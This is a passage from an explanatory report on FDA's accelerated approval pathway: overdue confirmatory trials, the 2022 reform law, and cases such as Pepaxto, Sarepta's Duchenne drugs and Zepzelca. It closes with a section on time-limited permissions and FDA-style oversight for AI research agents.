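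The surrogate later gained some support. In 2023 FDA converted the approval of a similar drug, Leqembi, to full approval after a trial found that it modestly slowed patients' decline. But a surrogate is normally useful because nobody has yet measured the outcome that matters. Biogen had already measured it in two large trials with conflicting results, so FDA was using the surrogate to approve Aduhelm despite unclear evidence of benefit.

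Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year and halved the price within months. In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most Americans with Alzheimer's disease, said it would cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients could afford it themselves, so the decision limited its use far more than anything in its approval did.

FDA had given Biogen until 2030, almost nine years, to report a confirmatory trial. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial to concentrate on Leqembi. As a result, the trial never determined whether Aduhelm works.

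### The Inspector General's count

The Aduhelm approval also led the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits FDA and the department's other agencies, to review the whole accelerated approval scheme. The first report from that review, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, came out in September 2022.

RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval* reports that of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, 139 had completed confirmatory trials, 35 had been withdrawn and 104 had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 were past their original completion date, and CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* reports that four were more than five years late. Common causes of delay included changes in standard treatment and sales of drugs from one company to another,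 according to BioPharma Dive.

Many of the 104 incomplete trials weren't due yet, because FDA had granted a quarter of all its accelerated approvals in 2020 and 2021, and completed trials had taken 48 months on average. The 35 overdue trials are better evidence of a problem, but that count leaves out approvals like Aduhelm's, whose original deadline gave the maker most of a decade to finish its trial.

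Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. Some of the drugs probably work, so not all of that money was wasted. But insurers paid without knowing which drugs worked for longer than FDA and the makers had planned.

### The expiry date that Congress left out

Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House committee responsible for FDA, proposed a much stronger reform in March 2022. Under his bill, the *Accelerated Approval Integrity Act of 2022*, an approval would have expired automatically one year after the target date for completing its confirmatory trial, and no later than five years after it was granted. The clause would have applied only to approvals granted after the bill became law.

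An approval would remain in force if a trial had verified the benefit, or if FDA determined that the maker had made "adequate progress" on its trials. Citeline's *US FDA Accelerated Approvals Could Expire Under New Legislation* called the second exception a "big loophole". It would have worked much like a European renewal. Read literally, it might even have covered a completed trial that had failed, because completing a trial is progress.

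The bill would still have required FDA to make a finding to keep an unconfirmed drug on the market, whereas now it has to act to remove one. The exception would also have protected useful drugs with slow trials, including those for the 23 converted cancer indications that a strict five-year limit would have interrupted.

A rival Republican proposal had no expiry dates, according to Citeline's *GOP Accelerated Approval Proposal Could Expand Eligibility For US FDA Pathway*. That spring, leaders of both parties on the House committee agreed on a joint package that left out automatic expiry. In Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Seek to Boost FDA Power Over Fast-Tracked Drugs*, Reshma Ramachandran, a Yale physician who had testified to the committee, welcomed the package but was disappointed to lose a mechanism that would "compel the sponsor to complete their trials in a timely manner".

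FDA's Commissioner, Robert Califf, also thought unfinished trials were the main problem, and called the lack of assurance that they would be done "a real lesion in the system". The joint package addressed this by giving FDA more power over drugmakers.

Congress renewed the FDA's funding from industry fees in September 2022 without including the reforms. It passed them that December in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, part of a large spending law.

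### What the law changed

Most of the new rules are in the U.S. Code section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or to start within a set time after approval. It must specify the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets, milestones and a target completion date. If FDA decides that no confirmatory trial is needed, it must publish its reasons.

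These conditions partly define the "due diligence" that the 1992 rule required but did not explain. If a maker misses its enrolment target, FDA now has a specific ground for withdrawing approval. But if FDA again gave a company nearly nine years, as it did Biogen, the company could be diligent and still leave patients waiting years for trial results.

Makers must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of every year. Pallone's bill would have required a report every 90 days.

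Congress also made it a prohibited act to neglect a confirmatory trial or fail to file these reports on time, so the government can seek a court order or prosecute. This could be useful where patients depend on a drug, because officials can put pressure on the company without withdrawing it. But prosecution is a drastic response to slow enrolment, and by 2009 FDA had not even used its power to impose fines.

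A small change in the statute's wording affects the burden of proof. FDA could previously withdraw a drug if other evidence demonstrated that it "is not safe or effective". Now the evidence only has to demonstrate that the drug "is not shown to be" safe or effective. This weakens the argument some advisers made about Makena, that nobody had shown the drug to be useless.

The law also set up a council of senior FDA officials to make decisions about accelerated approval more consistent. FDA largely decides how much the council does. In a follow-up review of 24 drugs, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* found that FDA had approved three despite objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. For two of the three, FDA had considered analyses that were not in the maker's original plan. OIG recommended that FDA define when staff must consult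 the council. AJMC (2025) reports that FDA disagreed, although the council had met several times.

None of these provisions changes the default rule. Congress kept the word "may" in the withdrawal clause and set no deadline for FDA to propose withdrawal after a trial fails.

### The old and new withdrawal procedures

Drug makers no longer get a hearing, which is the biggest procedural change. Some of the details in the right-hand column come from FDA's December 2024 draft guidance on accelerated approval.

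| Step | Under the 1992 rule | Under the 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's response to the notice | 15 days to request a hearing, 30 days to submit data | Usually 30 days to appeal or request a meeting |
| How the maker argues its case | Hearing with speakers and questions from each side | Written appeal, and a meeting with the Commissioner or a delegate |
| Outside advisers | Sat at the hearing, even if advisers had already considered the drug | Meet once, usually before FDA proposes withdrawal |
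| Public comment | No separate step in the rule | Required, usually for 30 days, with a published response |
| Who decides | The Commissioner | The Commissioner, or a delegate who took no part in the proposal |
| Deadline for the decision | None | None |
| Status of the drug meanwhile | Approved | Approved |

Pallone's bill would have given drugmakers less protection than the law Congress passed, with no right to a meeting and an advisory committee only if FDA wanted one. The law let any withdrawal already announced in the Federal Register continue under the old rules, so the 30-month dispute over Makena ended without the new procedure.

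The draft guidance would rule out some of the tactics that prolonged earlier disputes. A maker that has already appeared before the advisers generally cannot present new analyses on appeal, unless it had no reasonable way to present them earlier. The person deciding the appeal should avoid discussing the case privately with either side. The law doesn't require this, but Commissioner Hamburg adopted a similar practice for Avastin.

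Under the guidance, FDA also "generally intends" to withdraw an approval, unless there are unusual circumstances, if the official deciding an appeal finds that trials do not verify the drug's benefit. This is close to a commitment and goes further than anything FDA was willing to promise GAO in 2009. But it applies only once FDA staff have proposed a withdrawal, and the guidance sets no timeline for doing so.

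The law required FDA to publish draft guidance on the procedure within 18 months. FDA was nearly six months late, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anything Worth Doing Is Worth Doing Right* (2024).

### When is a trial "underway"?

FDA was insisting on early confirmatory trials before it explained what it required. In March 2024 it refused to approve Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’* reports that Regeneron executive Andres Sirulnik complained that the industry needed to know what "well underway" meant.

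FDA answered in its January 2025 draft guidance. It generally intends to consider a trial underway if:

1. the target completion date is consistent with running the trial diligently;
2. the maker's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time;
3. the trial has begun enrolling patients.

To judge the second condition, FDA will look at how fast patients are joining the trial and how many hospitals or clinics are taking part. The maker should propose benchmarks for these before it applies for approval. Patients in a small initial group used to settle the dose do not count, because that stage does not test whether the drug helps. If FDA expects patients to stop joining once they can get the drug outside the trial, it may require full enrolment before approval.

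There are sensible exceptions. A company cannot test a treatment for an outbreak that hasn't happened, and some diseases are so rare that an early randomised trial may be impractical. The FDA may also approve a drug whose trial has missed its benchmarks if the agency accepts the maker's explanation and plan.

That last exception could weaken the policy if FDA uses it often. Still, FDA has the most leverage before approval, because the company can't sell the drug until the agency agrees. Enrolment targets are much harder to enforce after approval, when enforcement means taking a drug away from patients.

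FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in May 2026 and seems not to have finalised it since. The agency can apply the underlying law without final guidance, as it did with odronextamab, but companies have no settled definition to plan around.

### Pepaxto: a failed trial ten weeks after approval

Melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) is a chemotherapy drug for multiple myeloma. FDA gave it accelerated approval on 26 February 2021 for patients who had already received at least four treatments. In the supporting trial, which had no comparison group, 23.7% of 97 patients responded. None had a complete response, and the median response lasted 4.2 months. These figures and most of the history that follows come from FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024).

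The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, was already well advanced. Its investigators randomly assigned 495 patients to either Pepaxto or an existing myeloma drug, pomalidomide, each with the steroid dexamethasone. The Swedish maker, Oncopeptides, sent FDA the first results on 7 May 2021, ten weeks after the approval.

| Result in OCEAN | Pepaxto | Pomalidomide | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
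| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 6.9 months | 4.9 months | 0.82 (0.66–1.01) |
| Median survival | 19.7 months | 25.0 months | 1.10 (0.85–1.44) |

The trial mainly tested whether Pepaxto delayed the cancer's progression, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients on Pepaxto also seemed to die sooner. That difference could be due to chance, but a longer follow-up showed the same pattern, with a hazard ratio for death of 1.14 (a ratio below 1 would favour Pepaxto).

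FDA acted quickly at first, restricting trials of Pepaxto in July 2021 and warning doctors and patients of a possible increase in deaths. Its advisers were due to meet on 28 October to discuss the results. On 22 October, Oncopeptides asked FDA to withdraw the approval and stopped selling the drug in the United States, and FDA cancelled the meeting.

In January 2022 Oncopeptides took back the request. FDA had to schedule another meeting, and in September the advisers voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. The agency formally proposed withdrawing approval on 7 July 2023, and the company appealed.

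### The appeal

Oncopeptides argued that OCEAN had succeeded. The agreed analysis had not counted 29 patients in the pomalidomide group as having progressed. Their cancer seemed to have grown, but their doctors had not confirmed this with a second measurement. When Oncopeptides counted these patients as having progressed, Pepaxto's advantage became statistically significant.

The reanalysis barely changed the estimated benefit, which was about two months before and after, and it did not improve the survival result. Oncopeptides blamed the survival result on pomalidomide, saying that with such drugs, delaying the cancer's growth doesn't reliably go with longer survival.

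Peter Marks, who headed FDA's centre for biological products and decided the appeal for the Commissioner, thought there was a simpler explanation. Pepaxto damages the bone marrow, so patients who had taken it might have tolerated their next treatment less well. In OCEAN, 90% of patients on Pepaxto had severe side effects, compared with 74% on pomalidomide. The gap in deaths was widest more than 60 days after the last dose, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

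As a fallback, the company sought to keep the drug available for a narrower group. Among patients aged 75 and over who had never had a stem cell transplant, those on Pepaxto lived almost four months longer than those on pomalidomide. Marks asked for more data on these 70 people and found that the pomalidomide patients had been sicker. They had typically had three earlier treatments, compared with two for the Pepaxto patients, and 65% of them had reduced kidney function, compared with 41% on Pepaxto. These differences could easily explain the gap in survival.

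Oncopeptides also pointed to Europe, where regulators had authorised the drug as Pepaxti for a somewhat different group of patients. Marks replied that he had to apply US law. The disagreement resembles the one over Avastin and suggests that OCEAN could be read in more than one way. FDA still had the stronger case, because patients had other treatments and the company's best results all came from analyses it had chosen after seeing the data.

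Marks withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) note in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* that it was the third accelerated approval FDA had ended by its own order, after Avastin's breast cancer indication and Makena.

### Was it faster?

The contested part was faster, with FDA taking seven and a half months from proposal to withdrawal, against 11 for Avastin. Marks met the two sides in early October, less than three months after the proposal, and then took almost five months to decide. In Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*, he credits the procedure's clear structure, under which everyone "knew what needed to happen at the right times". But Conti (2024), in *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, describes the "expedited" process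 as "anything but fast".

Both views are fair, depending on the starting date used. Pepaxto's withdrawal took more than 33 months from the first OCEAN results, compared with 24 months for Avastin under the old rules. Some of the apparent gain in speed also comes from holding the advisers' meeting before the proposal, so that it no longer counts towards the length of the dispute. Pepaxto's meeting took place almost ten months before the proposal.

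The company's change of mind explains part of the delay. FDA may also have waited for the new law, which Congress passed three months after the advisers voted. Waiting would have been reasonable, because a withdrawal announced before the law took effect could have continued under the old procedure, with a full hearing. But waiting for the law doesn't explain the six months between the law and the proposal.

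Future cases could be somewhat quicker. Marks responded at length to the company's arguments for keeping Pepaxto on the market, although the law did not require this once he had found grounds for withdrawal. The draft guidance advises against such detailed responses in most cases, which should reduce the work.

Patients were exposed for much less than the 33 months, because Oncopeptides stopped US sales five and a half months after the results and never resumed them. This also made Pepaxto an easy first case. The company earned nothing from the drug in the United States while it appealed, so it had little to gain from delay, and no patients were buying a product that FDA was about to remove. A maker with large US sales would still have an incentive to prolong the dispute, as Genentech had with Avastin.

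## 2024–2026: overdue trials and drugs that stay on sale in the United States

The US reform law of December 2022 has not yet led to more withdrawals. Fourteen cancer indications lost their accelerated approval in 2021 and 2022, before Congress passed the law, and 13 have lost it in the almost four years since. At the start of 2026, makers were late with 24 required confirmatory studies. Some drugs have stayed on sale after their trials failed, including two for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

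### How much faster are withdrawals?

Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, compared cancer indications from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2, and the median time to full approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3.

The recent figures are too low because they leave out slower cases that have not ended yet. The dates on FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals allow a rough estimate of the effect. The 22 withdrawn indications that FDA approved since 2014 lasted a median of 3.3 years. FDA approved eight of them in 2020 or 2021, and all eight ended in under four years. Without those eight, the median rises to 4.1 years, which is still less than half the older figure of 9.5 years. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, although the older figure comes from only nine withdrawals.

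It is less certain that conversions have become faster. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives the same 2.3-year median for the most recent decade of approvals, but notes that this figure "will change as the cohort continues to convert". AACR reports on a study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff that followed cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for at least five years. Within that group, withdrawal times fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, but conversion times rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

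The median time to withdrawal, 3.2 years, will probably rise. FDA's list of pending cancer approvals, as of July 2026, includes eight from 2025. The agency gave their makers a median of about four years to complete the confirmatory trials. Five of the eight trials are due more than 3.2 years after approval, so if one of those drugs doesn't work, the company may take longer than that to find out.

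### Seventeen months without a cancer withdrawal

| Year | Cancer indications withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 1992–2019 | 6 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7 |
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 0 |
| 2026, to October | 4 |

The figures up to 2025 come from FDA's list. In May 2026 the latest entry on that list was still Trodelvy's bladder cancer indication, which ended on 22 November 2024. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), an analysis by a technology vendor, lists three indications that ended later: Xpovio for a type of lymphoma on 30 April 2026, and Tazverik for another lymphoma and a rare sarcoma on 22 June. Zepzelca's indication for previously treated small cell lung cancer ended on 30 September.

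A lull after 2022 was likely with or without the law, because FDA's review of failed immunotherapy trials had cleared a backlog. Slow cases gradually change the statistics. FDA approved Tazverik and Zepzelca in 2020, so their indications lasted about six years before withdrawal in 2026. The four withdrawals that year raise the median time to withdrawal for indications approved since 2014 from 3.3 to about 3.7 years. They also raise the withdrawn share of resolved cancer approvals granted up to 2022 from about 21% to 24%.

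The law could do more by getting trials started early. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at approval took a median of 2.78 years to convert, compared with 5.59 years for the others. FDA can now require trials to start early. It describes the trial as ongoing for at least six of the ten pending cancer indications it approved between January 2025 and May 2026. But early trials were already common among successful drugs before the law, with 81 of the 102 conversions that Tibau and colleagues studied having one, so it is too soon to say whether the new power has made a difference.

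FDA also does not have to use this power. An expert interviewed in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) said the law's provisions are generally "discretionary rather than mandatory".

### How many trials are overdue

Before the reform, makers often missed deadlines for follow-up trials. RAPS describes a study of 177 such trials for indications that received accelerated approval between January 2012 and July 2021. Makers missed the due date for 54% of the trials. Of the late trials, 24 eventually finished, a median of 1.8 years late.

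The most recent count is by Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*. They searched FDA's database for confirmatory requirements whose original report date had passed by the end of 2025 and whose status was still "ongoing" or "delayed". They found 24, 20 of them for cancer drugs. Half were less than about five months late, and seven were more than a year late, the longest by 59 months.

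Dardouri and DiStefano also estimated how many people in the United States were eligible for each drug under its label. The largest group was about 34,000 to 36,000 people with a form of lung cancer that adagrasib (Krazati) treats. The smallest was about 334 people with synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, who could receive the cell therapy Tecelra. Many of these people may never have taken the drug. Tecelra's study was apparently only one day late when the researchers took their count, since FDA gives its original deadline as 31 December 2025.

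A second count covers only cancer drugs approved on trials with no comparison group. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, found 67 such US approvals still pending at the end of August 2025. The trial deadline had passed for 18 of them (27%).

In China, which has a similar scheme, the deadline had passed for only 4 of 78 pending approvals (5%). Chinese regulators usually allow three to five years, while FDA gave more than five years for about a third of its trials, so short deadlines don't explain the American delays. But the Chinese scheme is younger, and fewer of its deadlines have arrived. Many companies also apply in China only after their drugs have succeeded elsewhere, which makes the remaining trials less risky.

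Counts of overdue trials miss some of the worst delays because FDA sometimes replaces an old requirement with a new one. The lymphoma drug Folotyn, for example, had missed its original deadlines long before 2023. It is probably not among the 24, since the longest delay among them is under five years.

A missed deadline can also mean that a trial finished without settling the question. Columvi, another lymphoma drug, had an original deadline of September 2024. According to IntuitionLabs, its maker, Genentech, completed a trial in 274 patients, only 25 of them in North America. In May 2025, FDA's advisers voted 8 to 1 that the results did not support extending the drug's use to a broader group of US patients. FDA rejected the broader use that July but left the original approval in place while it discussed another trial.

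Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* is more reassuring. Of 344 accelerated approvals granted up to December 2024, 110 were unresolved, of which 87 were less than five years old and 23 were at least five years old. The group concludes that most pending drugs are moving through their trials on schedule. The ages of the approvals are not enough to establish this, because a three-year-old approval can already be overdue if its trial was meant to take two years.

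Other studies that FDA orders after approval also run late. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA approved it in 2021 over objections from some of its own experts and required a long-term safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the maker had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing the approval.

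Tavneos had an ordinary approval, so its safety study does not belong in a count of overdue confirmatory trials. But the case suggests that overdue studies are a problem well beyond provisional approvals, since a maker has little to gain from finishing a study quickly once its drug is on sale.

### Folotyn: approved in 2009, with an answer due in 2030

FDA gave pralatrexate (Folotyn) accelerated approval in 2009 for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, that had returned or resisted treatment. In 2014 it approved Beleodaq for the same patients. Spectrum Pharmaceuticals owned both drugs at the time, and FDA combined their requirements into one trial that would also show which drug did better against standard treatment, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Will Make Advisory Committee Review Of Accelerated Approvals An Annual Event*.

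A shared trial made scientific sense because few people have this lymphoma, and two separate trials would have competed for patients. It also meant that Folotyn's confirmatory testing started over after the drug had been on the market for five years.

Both drugs later passed to Acrotech Biopharma. By November 2023 the company was proposing a new trial, with a final report expected in 2030, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's oncology office uses adcom spotlight timely accelerated approval confirmation*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA eyes efficacy of 900K cancer drug* reports that FDA took the two drugs to its outside advisers, who urged Acrotech to move faster.

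If Acrotech meets the 2030 date, doctors will have prescribed Folotyn for 21 years before anyone knows whether it helps. Under Japan's scheme, the maker would have had to apply again by 2019, even with the longest possible extension. Istodax, a third drug for the same lymphoma, lost its approval in 2021, ten years after FDA granted it.

### Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy

People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Exondys 51 and related drugs make cells skip part of the faulty genetic instructions (an exon) so they can produce a shortened dystrophin. The idea is reasonable because people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, have shortened dystrophin at roughly 10% to 50% of the normal level.

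FDA approved Exondys 51 in 2016 despite weak early evidence and sharp internal disagreement. Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of normal to make a benefit reasonably likely. In the trials it stayed below 1%, and patients could not walk further in six minutes. The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, later missed the deadline for confirming the benefit.

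Sarepta was also late with the trials of its newer exon-skipping drugs. In November 2025 it announced results for two of them, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45. After 96 weeks, patients on the drugs were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. Sarepta said it would still seek full approval.

Under US law, Sarepta can keep selling the drugs while it argues about the results. If the approvals had carried an expiry date, it would have needed a favourable decision to continue selling them.

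FDA gave Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys accelerated approval in 2023 for young children with Duchenne who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Children on Elevidys did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could stand up or walk ten metres, but Sarepta had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from those.

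In June 2024 FDA nevertheless converted the accelerated approval to a traditional one for children who could walk, and added an accelerated approval for patients who could not. Parents and patient groups had argued that the improvements on secondary measures mattered in daily life. They are well placed to judge which abilities matter, and a useful gain in one movement can be missed by a scale that combines many. But whether Elevidys caused the gains is a statistical question, and a trial with several secondary measures will often produce a few good results by chance.

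Several patients then died of acute liver failure. FDA, under new leadership, bypassed the withdrawal procedure and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys. Families protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. On 12 January 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, it removed the indication for patients who could not walk, about 19 months after granting it.

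The abrupt halt shows how a formal procedure helps patients as well as companies, because it gives families time to comment and plan. But the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals no longer covered the main use of Elevidys, because FDA had already converted that approval to a full one. That use therefore counts as a success in the statistics, although the confirmatory trial missed its goal.

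### Ocaliva: refused full approval but still on sale

Ocaliva, which treats primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic bile duct disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. Its confirmatory trial did not show that the drug reduced the risk of death, liver transplants or other serious complications. The maker, Intercept Pharmaceuticals, also had an analysis in which patients on Ocaliva did better than untreated patients whose records came from ordinary medical care.

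FDA's advisers voted that the evidence did not support full approval of Ocaliva. That was the safer conclusion, because the untreated patients may have differed from the treated ones in ways the records did not show. Doctors had also seen serious liver injuries in patients taking the drug.

In 2024, the FDA refused to convert the approval of Intercept's drug to a full one but left the drug on sale. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, the FDA halted clinical trials of the drug and asked Intercept to withdraw it. Intercept agreed that September, and the approval formally ended on 24 November. European regulators had already decided to revoke their own approval, though a court delayed the revocation.

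In Japan, refusing full approval also ends the provisional approval. For Ocaliva, FDA had to make a second decision, and it did so only after new evidence of harm. Lumakras, a cancer drug, is now in the same position Ocaliva was. FDA has refused it full approval and set a February 2028 deadline for another trial, but the drug remains on sale.

### Oxbryta and Zepzelca: approvals that ended quickly

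Pfizer took its sickle cell drug Oxbryta off the market in 2024 because of safety concerns, less than five years after FDA approved it. The company acted voluntarily, so FDA did not have to propose a withdrawal or hear an appeal.

Evidence of harm also led to several of the other recent withdrawals. The approval of Andexxa, which reverses blood thinners, ended in December 2025. In its confirmatory trial, 14.6% of patients on the drug developed blood clots, against 6.9% of those on usual care. Tazverik's approval ended after its trial showed a higher rate of new blood cancers. FDA told GAO in 2009 that it could commit in advance to withdrawing a drug only where a trial clearly showed harm. It has since acted on failed trials without such evidence, but it still seems to respond fastest when there is evidence of harm.

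Zepzelca is an exception, because its maker gave up the indication over a lack of benefit alone. FDA approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, describes the confirmatory trial, LAGOON, which randomly assigned 724 people to three groups:

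| Treatment | Patients | Median survival | Serious treatment-related side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zepzelca alone | 240 | 8.7 months | 35% |
| Lower dose of Zepzelca with irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months | 62.6% |
| Topotecan or irinotecan | 242 | 10.7 months | 64.4% |

Neither group given Zepzelca lived longer than patients on ordinary chemotherapy, and median survival was two months shorter for those who took Zepzelca alone. Jazz Pharmaceuticals could have argued that Zepzelca alone was much easier to tolerate, which matters to people with less than a year to live, but FDA had asked whether the drug lengthened life.

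Jazz announced the results on 12 June 2026 and said on 3 August that it would ask FDA to remove the indication. The indication ended on 30 September, 110 days after Jazz announced the results. Among the failed cancer trials that Gyawali and colleagues studied, the median time from negative results to withdrawal was 1.6 years.

The company had less to lose because FDA had approved Zepzelca with Tecentriq in October 2025 as maintenance treatment for small cell lung cancer, based on a separate trial, and that approval continues. Sarepta had no similar approval to rely on for its exon-skipping drugs. It took 110 days to act on LAGOON's results, but patients had waited six years for them.

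### The Inspector General's review

The HHS Inspector General's January 2025 follow-up to the Aduhelm case raised concerns about three drugs that FDA had approved despite objections from its reviewers or advisers. By then, two were off the market and the third's confirmatory trial was delayed. The benefit of all three remained unconfirmed, but three drugs are too few to prove that the objectors were generally right.

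The auditors found that some records of FDA's meetings with companies were missing or incomplete for drugs in the sample, and FDA agreed to keep better records. It declined the other recommendation, to define when staff must consult its accelerated approval council, and the Inspector General closed that recommendation as "unimplemented" on 18 May 2026.

The council met three times in 2025, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. Its members discussed recent approvals, how outside advisers should take part in withdrawals, and drugmakers' progress reports on their trials. Because no rule requires FDA to refer drugs to the council, the agency could still approve another drug like Aduhelm without consulting it. FDA may reasonably want to avoid another review for urgent drugs, but a rule could have applied only when the agency's own staff or advisers object.

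### When the results are ambiguous

For their 2026 review, Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations. The interviewees regarded FDA's flexibility as acceptable in exchange for access to new drugs. In a similar exercise in 2021, many had thought the flexibility was easy to abuse.

The interviewees thought an imperfect duty to run a trial was better than none, partly because they worried that some policymakers might prefer to let companies sell drugs after proving only that they are safe. They all rejected that idea, because insurers might not have to pay for such drugs and companies would have little reason to find out whether the drugs worked.

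Flexibility is easiest to defend for very rare diseases. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, which weakens the heart and slows growth in boys. FDA turned down Forzinity, a drug for the disease, more than once before granting it accelerated approval in September 2025, based on patients' knee muscle strength. Its maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had laid off 30% of its staff after one refusal. The company had planned to pay for a confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval. If FDA had required the trial to be under way before approval, the company might never have been able to afford it.

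This argument does not justify every late trial. Dardouri and DiStefano's overdue list includes a drug for more than 30,000 people with lung cancer. Friends of Cancer Research, which defends the scheme, sees recruitment as a problem mainly for rare diseases other than cancer. But 20 of the 24 overdue requirements are for cancer drugs.

Regulators also argue that a drug may work even if a trial fails to show it, as happened with Iressa. Waiting to withdraw the drug is sensible if another trial will soon test the explanation for the failure. But patients who take the drug in the meantime have less protection than those in a trial, where an independent board monitors the results and can recommend stopping. Harms often become clear before benefits do, so doctors may know that a drug damages the liver years before they know whether it helps.

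Critics also see delay as a warning sign. Tibau and colleagues found that trials of the most beneficial cancer drugs tended to finish first. Drugs that improved quality of life took a median of 2.29 years to convert, compared with 4.22 years for drugs that did not. Drugs with a prominent safety warning at approval also took longer. The researchers think patients and doctors should be cautious when a trial is late. The signal is modest because they studied only resolved approvals, and good drugs for slow diseases also need long trials.

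An indication can stay approved for years after the first negative trial results. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes an earlier study of four withdrawn cancer indications. The first negative results came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal followed 1 to 47 months later. Parikh and colleagues found a median of 46 months from approval to withdrawal for the five indications they studied.

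Still, removing every drug with an overdue trial would hurt some patients. Du and colleagues looked at 23 withdrawn US cancer indications that FDA had approved on trials with no comparison group. Sixteen were withdrawn because a confirmatory trial failed, and in their original trials tumours had responded in about 23% of patients. The other seven were withdrawn for reasons such as missing data, too few recruits or safety concerns. Their original response rate was about 45%, so some of those seven drugs probably worked.

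FDA could therefore consider the strength of the early evidence when a trial is late. If a cancer drug shrinks tumours in half of patients, its trial may deserve another year to finish recruiting. The case for giving Exondys 51 more time was much weaker, because the drug raised dystrophin to less than a tenth of the level FDA staff had thought necessary.

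## What the drug record suggests for expiring permissions given to AI research agents

AI companies now let AI systems do part of their research, including research on how to build better AI. These systems, called agents, can write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

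Permission to use an AI research agent could end on a set date unless the company produces new evidence that the agent is safe. Drug regulators have tried several versions of this. Any lesson for AI is an inference, but late evidence and repeated extensions could cause problems for almost any provisional permission.

### Proposals that draw on drug approval

Researchers first looked to drug regulators for ways to check AI models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what regulators of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, could learn from FDA oversight. It proposed applying the FDA's principles for high-risk medical devices, according to dig.watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*.

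The AI Now Institute, a US research group, was more cautious. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found the FDA more instructive as a set of lessons about checking products before sale than as "a road map". One lesson was that the FDA makes companies produce information, which has helped build a field of expertise about drugs. *What Does the FDA Do?*, a chapter of the same study, adds that review before sale makes the manufacturer prove that a product is safe. Provisional approvals weaken this second advantage because sales start before the proof is complete.

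In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that drug-style approval would fit AI. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing plus a regulator's power to veto what the company does next. They argue that it works for drugs because regulators can identify the product, see that trials take place and measure familiar risks such as liver damage. AI developers can change a model's behaviour after training it, and nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't consider these obstacles permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

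Carpenter and Ezell also cite evidence that companies neglect the studies they commit to doing after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments. But Carpenter and Ezell give no figures on withdrawals, which matter more for a permission that is supposed to end.

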